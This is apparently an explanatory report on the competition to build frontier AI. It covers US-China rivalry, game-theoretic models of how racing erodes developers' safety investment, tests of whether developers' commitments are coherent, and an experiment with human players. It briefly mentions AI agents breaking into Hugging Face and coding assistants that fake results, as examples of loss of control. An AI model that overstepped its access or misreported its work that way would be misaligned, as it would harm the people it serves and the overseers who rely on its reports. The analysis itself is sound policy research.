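# Whether the race for AI supremacy can be combined with moral commitments, and how developers and states might coordinate

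## What is the race, and what would moral coherence require of those in it?

The "AI race" is the competition among companies, and among the states where they work, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading companies publish safety policies, and the two leading governments, the United States and China, have made at least one joint promise. In November 2024, their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons (RAND, *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, 2025). Whether anyone can keep such commitments and still compete depends a good deal on what they are competing for and what keeping a commitment would require.

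### The competitors and what they hope to win

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

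Investors fund much of the race and react sharply to any change in developers' ranking. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. The chipmaker Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

A company that leads in AI gains revenue and market share. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI dangers (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the leader also gets first choice of talent and data and a chance to set industry standards. States care about standards too. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott sees China's freely downloadable models partly as a way to shape technical standards and rely less on American technology.

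Governments also think about military power. RAND, a US policy research organisation, describes the hope, or fear, of "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm an opponent's intelligence systems and cyber defences. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing along other axes of progress, in response to Beijing's policy and the constraints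 on their industry.

The largest prize is control of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress may accelerate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The first company or state to do this might widen its lead over everyone else. People sometimes call the result cognitive supremacy, meaning a lead in general AI capability large enough to give a lasting economic, military or political advantage. The phrase has no settled definition, and nobody has shown how large such a lead would have to be.

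### Three races under one name

Companies compete for customers and capital. This race has no end, and its prize can be shared. A developer that releases its model three months late loses sales and perhaps a funding round, but can try again with the next model.

States compete for power, and it is hard to say which is ahead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses no single definition of the race, and its editors mention a count of five separate races between the United States and China alone. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, disputes the usual evidence that China is catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese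 developers lack. Some researchers return to China from American laboratories, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian objects that people bundle talent, energy, data and commercial uptake together with frontier capability, then treat a Chinese strength in any of them as a reason not to regulate in the United States.

The third race is towards a supposed finishing line, after which nobody can catch the leader. Its stakes are much higher than those of the other races, since second place might mean permanent subordination. That makes it tempting to invoke those stakes for smaller purposes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which has argued against specific rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, on the ground that they would hurt America's prospects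 in the AGI race against China. Copyright costs matter to the race for customers and capital, but the argument gets its force from the stakes of the race to the finishing line.

### Is there a finishing line?

Those who think so usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that AGI would bring one, describe the reasoning this way. AGI could automate most labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up science and the economy. Economic and technical superiority would then lead to military superiority. If AI also takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous before anyone reacts, which is known as an intelligence explosion. The idea has some support among specialists. In a 2023 survey of 2,778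 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half put the chance at 50% or higher that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the finishing-line view by comparing AI progress to a ladder of capability levels. That view needs a rung from which the holder dominates everyone below, including a rival one rung down. But domination may require a gap of 15 rungs, and such gaps are hard to open. A follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, well short of what would stop a determined state. A rival that fears subjugation might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The leader also has to stay in control of its own systems, which an intelligence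 explosion would make harder.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with a vast AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A disarming first strike would be immensely complex and impossible to test under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. Matan Chorev, a RAND research director, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that the great powers will still depend on outsiders for resources, inputs and markets, and will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI advantages into dominance.

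Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of this settles the matter. The best available measurement is probably the roughly six-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones, which has stayed short despite a huge difference in computing power. This counts against the idea that leaders easily pull away. But during that period humans still directed most AI research and, according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese developers kept up only with American help. There is no data on an intelligence explosion, which would be a different situation.

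*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) handles uncertainty about the finishing line sensibly, by making it an adjustable assumption. In its formal model, the winner's advantage is a variable that runs from 0 (winning brings nothing extra) to 1 (winner takes all).

Believing that the race has a finish line affects behavior even if no such line exists. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage would drive an all-out race, and that such a race is a serious danger to the United States. The expectation also makes it hard to say when a lead is big enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the country would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

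### Why each competitor prefers speed

Racing means developing capability as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Pacing means holding progress to a rate that safety work can match, without necessarily stopping. Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm, including any delay before a release.

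Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between care (a measured pace and ample safety investment) and speed. The payoffs below follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who stress that only the order of the numbers matters. Higher numbers are better.

| | B chooses care | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A chooses speed** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

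If B takes care, A gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If B goes for speed, A gets 0 from care and 2 from speed. So speed is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose speed and get 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and players can reach the worse outcome without being wicked or stupid. States can have more harmful options. In the simplest model of the United States and China in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation yields the most growth, but the two sides settle into mutual sabotage.

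The result depends entirely on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive lead is doubtful, and the reward for racing together from 2 to 1, because the dangers are greater than racers admit. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their own numbers this is only barely true. Racing now scores the same as care against a careful rival, and it still wins by 1 to 0 against a rival who races. Two careful developers who trust each other therefore no longer have a reason to defect, but developers without that trust still do.

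With more than two players, the dilemma becomes a collective action problem: everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each would rather leave it to the others. Grey and Segerie describe developers who benefit from their competitors' safety work and prefer not to pay for their own. Even a company that sincerely wants to cooperate can't credibly promise to if nothing enforces the promise. The table also leaves out losses to the public. Part of the danger a developer creates by moving fast falls on others, and the developer doesn't count it, a problem known as the hazard externality.

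Unilateral restraint, which is slowing down or taking more care without assurance that rivals will do the same, puts a developer in the cell worth 0. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A common rule, a limit or duty that binds every competitor, would remove that cell. Grey and Segerie point to drug companies, which compete fiercely but rarely by skipping safety tests, because regulators won't approve an untested drug and the courts make harm expensive.

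### Safety is only part of ethics

Safety here means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. An error as small as a wrong sign can cause an accident. Grey and Segerie recall that OpenAI staff once inverted the reward while training the language model GPT-2, so that the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could, and noticed only when the training had finished. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person, such as a cyberattack. Loss of control covers systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues see an early form of this in the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

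Wider ethics covers surveillance, weapons, the effect on workers and the fair treatment of people about whom AI systems make decisions. A system that is safe in the narrow sense can still do harm in these areas. One example is a surveillance tool that works exactly as its buyer intends. The categories overlap (Grey and Segerie classify autonomous weapons under misuse), but competition probably affects them differently.

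Safety work takes time and computing power, which a racing developer is short of. But some safety failures also hurt the developer. Customers abandon a coding assistant that fakes its results, and a real loss of control would harm the winner of the race too. An ethical limit may take no research time. A company that turns down a surveillance contract loses the revenue, perhaps to a rival, but the people the contract would have harmed were never its customers, so self-interest gives it much less reason to refuse. Grey and Segerie note that healthy market competition did not prevent the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms. A developer could therefore raise its safety budget and drop its restrictions on military work in the same year, so evidence about one kind of commitment should not be treated as evidence about the other.

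### Three tests of moral coherence

"Moral coherence" is not an established term in AI policy. Its working definition here is agreement between the values an actor states, what it does and spends under competitive pressure, and the rules it would have its rivals follow. An actor can be coherent without being good. For example, a developer that announced it would never slow down for anyone, and acted accordingly, would be coherent and alarming. Coherence is a demanding standard only for actors that profess to care about safety or ethics, which is nearly all of them, and for those it consists of three tests.

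**Does the actor say in advance when it would stop?** A company would naturally do this in its safety framework, the published policy saying which safeguards it will apply when its models reach given capabilities. A vague promise to be responsible doesn't meet this test, because any later decision would fit it. Conditional promises are harder to judge. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. The companies are candid about this condition in advance, but it makes their stopping points depend partly on the least careful rival, so outsiders can't know them beforehand.

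**Do a company's resources and decisions match its statements?** Grey and Segerie warn of "safety washing", in which companies publicise commitments while cutting corners on testing. Spending is one way to check for this. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that the team never received it. Spending can be hard to interpret, though, because work that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell. Decisions are better evidence, especially those in which the company gave something up for the sake of caution.

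Outsiders can see little of this without help. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use or stage of training. When several parties agree on limits, each also needs verification, a way to check that the others are keeping to them.

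Moral coherence would require an actor in the race to accept for itself the rules it wants for its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define "AGI Racing" as a policy that prioritizes refusing constraints on one's own development and slowing down one's competitors. By itself, that policy fails this test. An actor might still defend unequal treatment by a general principle, for example that governments answerable to voters may hold a lead which others may not. It would then have to accept that its own government may not hold a lead if it stops being answerable to voters.

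Governments complicate this last test because they owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that hold for everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that arise from a particular role, such as a leader's duty to protect a country's people. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk, to anyone of any nationality, should limit which strategies are permissible, and that a government may favour its own citizens within that limit, rather than trading the two kinds of reason off against each other. On this view, a state can seek an advantage over its rivals and remain coherent, so long as it grants them the same right and keeps to the limit.

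## Why would competition lead developers to take less care?

A prisoner's dilemma gives each developer only two options, care and speed. Real developers choose how much care to take, and the amount may depend on how far ahead they are, how badly they want to win and how much of the danger would fall on them. Economists and philosophers have built models that include these factors. The models can identify conditions under which even a developer that fears disaster has a reason to cut its precautions, though they can't prove that competition has made any company careless. Comparing several models shows which conclusions depend on one author's assumptions.

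### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster for every team.

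Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity is the ratio of a team's loss from coming second to its loss from a disaster, so ordinary commercial interest can produce it without any hatred. If a team decides a disaster would be worse than it had thought, its enmity falls, even if it feels the same about its rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to firms and gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: being first may bring only a modest advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

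Suppose there are two teams, and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. By going just below, the second team wins and has a chance of success of almost s − Δ. By staying behind, it lets the leader win, which gives it a payoff of 1 − e with probability s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

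s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Staying behind gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake with a level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 for staying behind. The leader therefore can't go above 0.4 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 60%, whereas without a rival the same team would have chosen complete safety.

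A lead of 0.5 would allow the leader to be completely safe. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety level would drop to 0.2. Two evenly matched teams would take no precautions, and disaster would be certain.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability decides the race and reducing safety gains a team little. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), which every team chooses.

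If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. In both cases, 1 is again the upper limit. When the maximum capability and the enmity are both 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |
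| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in this case, and generally in the model. However, the model's teams choose only once, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that such a static race leaves out whether rivals can observe and respond to each other.

The table also shows more danger with five teams than with two. When every team knows every capability, this is because the average lead shrinks from a third of the maximum capability with two teams to a sixth with five, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a maximum capability of 5 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

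### The danger that developers don't count

A team in this model cuts safety because it fears losing. The hazard externality gives developers another reason. Suppose three companies have equal amounts at stake, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would wipe out all three. If one company speeds up and slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, it considers the risk to its own business, but two thirds of the added expected loss falls on the other two. If it kept all the benefit of its speed, it would accept risks that the three together would reject.

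The public also stands to lose, but most models of the race leave out that loss. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include it by considering a firm that would pay for only part of the harm its technology might do. Such a firm won't necessarily release its technology too early, because it also receives only part of the benefit. They find that a monopolist releases at the right time for society only if the ratio of the harm it wouldn't pay for to the harm it would equals the ratio of consumers' gains to its profit. For example, a monopolist that would pay for a tenth of the harm has the right incentive only if consumers gain nine times its profit.

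In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate the effect of the risk that developers impose on one another from the effect of their contest for commercial leadership. He models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with the safety share fixed at 5%. A developer that does more capability research reaches the end of the period sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three.

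Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next, more dangerous level of capability, but it also means more months of running a system they don't yet fully understand. If they learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and neither rivals nor a group of cooperating companies would want it. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, delay reduces the danger.

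How much danger must one more month of delay remove before a developer will accept it? Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk. Under a common rule, everyone slows down together and nobody loses ground, so the only cost is that profits arrive later. Gan sets that cost at 0.25% a month. A developer acting alone requires more:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. Gan sets π, the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, at one half. κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning. Its value of 0.075 means that a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if it had no lead.

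The first term comes to 0.75%. It is three times the common-rule figure because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term, which comes from the contest, is 7.5%. A racing developer therefore won't accept another month of delay unless the delay removes about 8.3% of cumulative hazard, 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together.

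This difference leads to very different speeds:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

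The common rule in the last row would maximise the companies' combined payoff, with no weight on the public's safety. It still nearly stops capability research, and takeoff finishes within six years only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. Most of the benefit depends on a long delay. A rule that added only a year would leave almost even odds of catastrophe.

### What one careful developer achieves

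Gan then lets one developer adopt the 0.06% research share while the others do as they like. The others slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. A milder limit achieves a similar share of the reduction. If one developer limits itself to a 10% research share, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at that level.

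Gan finds that when developers start level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise by all three to adopt the low share wouldn't last without enforcement. Gan also doesn't expect the White House accord to slow developers down. Six technology companies signed this voluntary safety agreement in September 2026, and it sets no limit on speed.

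An eighteen-percentage-point fall in the chance of catastrophe would still be enormous by ordinary standards. But to achieve it, the restrained developer gives up most of its chance of winning the prize, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A developer that cared about those people might think this worthwhile, but the developers in Gan's model care only about their own payoffs.

### Would publishing everything slow the race?

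Gan finds that publishing AI research would slow it down in an idealised case where every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. The developers then share a single frontier and reach the end of takeoff on the same day, so research no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. With private research, a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the added danger. With a shared frontier, its work moves all three developers forward, but only a third as far as if all three had made the same effort. This reduces the developer's benefit from its own effort in the same proportion as the danger it counts, so it weighs the two as the group would. Average research falls to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, compared with 0.33% if speed merely stopped affecting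 the prize.

Real releases differ from this ideal. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for as long as the delay lasts, so part of the contest remains. Companies can also do private research on top of what they share, and published findings reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model. Gan also interprets the catastrophe as a loss of control over misaligned AI, so the calculation leaves out criminals and hostile governments that could use published findings.

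The effect of publication also depends on whether a team can still get ahead by cutting corners. In the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing knowledge could bring the teams level, and safety would then fall to zero because either team could still win by dropping one more precaution. Gan's developers can't get ahead this way because every gain reaches their rivals immediately. Open publication therefore slows the race only if it is complete enough that cutting corners no longer gives a team an advantage. A partial release that helps followers catch up, while the leader's next model stays secret, could make the race closer and more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend sharing technologies and discoveries, but because they think it could build trust and so reduce enmity.

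### Do more competitors make it worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings doom. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. This is a reason not to welcome more competitors in AGI, as economists do in most markets. If the engineers and chips of two companies were spread across six, more of them would be working on reaching AGI first and fewer on safety, so AGI would arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

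They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. A firm that leaves the race still suffers if someone else's AGI brings catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

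The article suggests that this helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it and asking for regulation. A firm in such a race can sincerely prefer a rule that slows everyone, so this behavior needn't be hypocritical. But a firm that expected a rule to hurt its rivals more than itself would make the same public request, so the request alone is weak evidence of moral coherence.

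Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also increases the danger depends on which side of the same cutoff the number of firms falls. UChicago Harris reports that in a market with few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers have enough to spend on both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one.

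*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest, but the loosest restrictions that any player chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The outcome is least safe with two competitors. It is safer with a single developer, and it also becomes safer as more competitors are added beyond two.

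In this model, each developer has less reason to be reckless as more rivals join. In a crowded contest, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to turn a loss into a win. The harm a developer suffers from ending the world doesn't shrink as a polluter's share of the damage does when more people share it, because the developer dies however many others die too. This result requires that players fear the catastrophe more than they value the prize, which is a mild condition.

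Gan's numbers point back the other way:

| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each new developer adds danger of its own, individual companies may do less capability research as the field grows, but total risk still rises from one developer to five in the cases Gan calculates.

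The models support the idea that having any rival is dangerous, but they differ on whether five rivals are more dangerous than three. That depends on whether the industry's resources are fixed, whether the most reckless developer alone determines the danger, and how much a small advance improves the chance of winning. These facts are uncertain for the real industry, so the number of competitors is a poor guide to its safety. The case for merging developers is weaker than it seems from any one of these papers, and under Polborn's assumptions, merging three companies into two would increase the risk.

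### Would a worse catastrophe make developers more careful?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that greater danger would not by itself slow the race. In the winner-takes-all race it models, every player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it. A player deciding whether to act now or wait therefore faces the same loss either way, so the loss doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. The paper also cites a model by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it.

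The cancellation is less complete in the other models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a worse disaster lowers enmity, which raises the leader's safety level. In Gan's model, a month of delay removes more hazard when the hazard is greater, so developers have more reason to wait if the prize is unchanged.

Fear of catastrophe can still be a weak restraint. In Polborn's numerical example, the player keenest to win values the prize at only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Two such players accept a 7% chance of catastrophe if a 10% stronger technology multiplies a player's odds against a rival by about 1.3, and a 42% chance if it multiplies them by about 17. These are the best equilibria. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because when one player has no restrictions, the others lose ground by keeping theirs and make nobody safer.

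Polborn also finds that players with different attitudes end up with the same restrictions, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. A cautious developer that is behind loosens its restrictions to match those of the most reckless one, because it can do so without adding to the danger. If a company joined the race to make it more careful, its values would make no difference to the outcome unless they changed what its least careful rival wanted or was able to do.

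Polborn's historical example is more encouraging about developers' values, but less encouraging about their ability to calculate risk. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any such risk. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Compton had decided in advance when he would stop, which is the first test of moral coherence. But Polborn calls the precision of the three-in-a-million figure "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the physicists had the wrong model of the explosion. Their model of a later explosion was badly wrong, and the test of the first dry-fuel hydrogen bomb released two and a half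 times the energy they had calculated. A developer can keep to its stopping point and still be reckless if its estimate of the risk is poor.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's percentages describe a scenario, despite their apparent precision. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share.

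The research share largely determines how important the contest appears. At a share of 50%, another month of delay would remove 8.3% of cumulative hazard. The cost of waiting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75% of developers' reluctance to accept that delay. The model attributes the rest to the contest because it includes no other explanation, as Gan acknowledges. It would therefore also attribute haste to the contest if the cause were something else, such as overconfidence about safety.

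Gan's estimate of how much of the extra risk comes from the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. If speed first stops affecting the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. If developers instead first start counting all the danger that their own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the extra risk to the contest.

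Gan also repeats the exercise with a lower estimate of the danger, a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan thinks the model's figure should be higher because it applies only if a rapid takeoff happens, but many researchers might still put it in the range where the contest explains little. In all these variations, developers who race go faster and run more risk than they would under a common rule.

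The length of takeoff matters less. When Gan assumes a period of 36 months at full speed, the common rule still cuts the risk from 75% to 4%. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes developers settle on a 50% research share, and at the original strength they race at the maximum share of 95%.

Armstrong and colleagues make a more basic assumption, that each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. But even in a fierce race, a developer would do the safety work that customers pay for. A model that allowed for this would predict a lower chance of disaster. The assumption fits better for precautions that delay a product without improving it, such as several more months of testing for a rare but catastrophic failure. Competition would still discourage these, since a developer that had done all the safety work that helps it compete would lose ground by doing more.

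Improving safety can also lead developers to move faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe is then 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. In another test, Gan makes safety research 25% more productive. This would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%. Both changes still reduce the risk, but racing cancels part of the benefit.

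In all the models that vary the reward for winning, developers take less care the more they gain by being ahead. They take less care when enmity is greater in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and when the contest is more decisive in Polborn's. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest reduces the risk under racing from 75% to 49%. Choi and colleagues find that a larger advantage for the first firm to release makes premature release more likely.

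Yet Choi and colleagues also find cases where competition makes firms too slow. Their two firms can release a technology immediately or spend a period testing it privately. If the technologies are similar, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own is likely to be safe, so each has a reason to let its rival go first. When the risk that the technology is unsafe is low, the firms tend to release too early. When the risk is higher, they may hold back more than would maximize their joint profits. When it is higher still, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. These firms, however, can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period and prevent any further harm. Letting a rival test the product on the public is much less attractive if the first failure could be irreversible.

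## How do people and AI models behave when they play the race in an experiment?

Formal models of the race predict what a calculating developer would do. Experiments can instead record what people choose when they play a simplified race and are paid according to the result. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such an experiment with online volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

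### A race for two pounds

Each participant represented a technology company and raced against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

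The companies also earned a small number of points each round. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

After the final round, only a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

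The payoff formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these average earnings, in points, for companies that make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, two companies that play Unsafe do slightly better than two that play Safe, so Unsafe was a sensible choice for participants in that group. At 60% and 90%, both companies would do much better if they both played Safe. But a company that always plays Safe is easy to exploit at every risk level, because a rival can beat it by playing Unsafe in one round. In a nine-round race, that round creates only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum is 90%.

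### People barely responded to the size of the risk

The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they played Unsafe.

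Both predictions were wrong. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to gamble made no clear difference.

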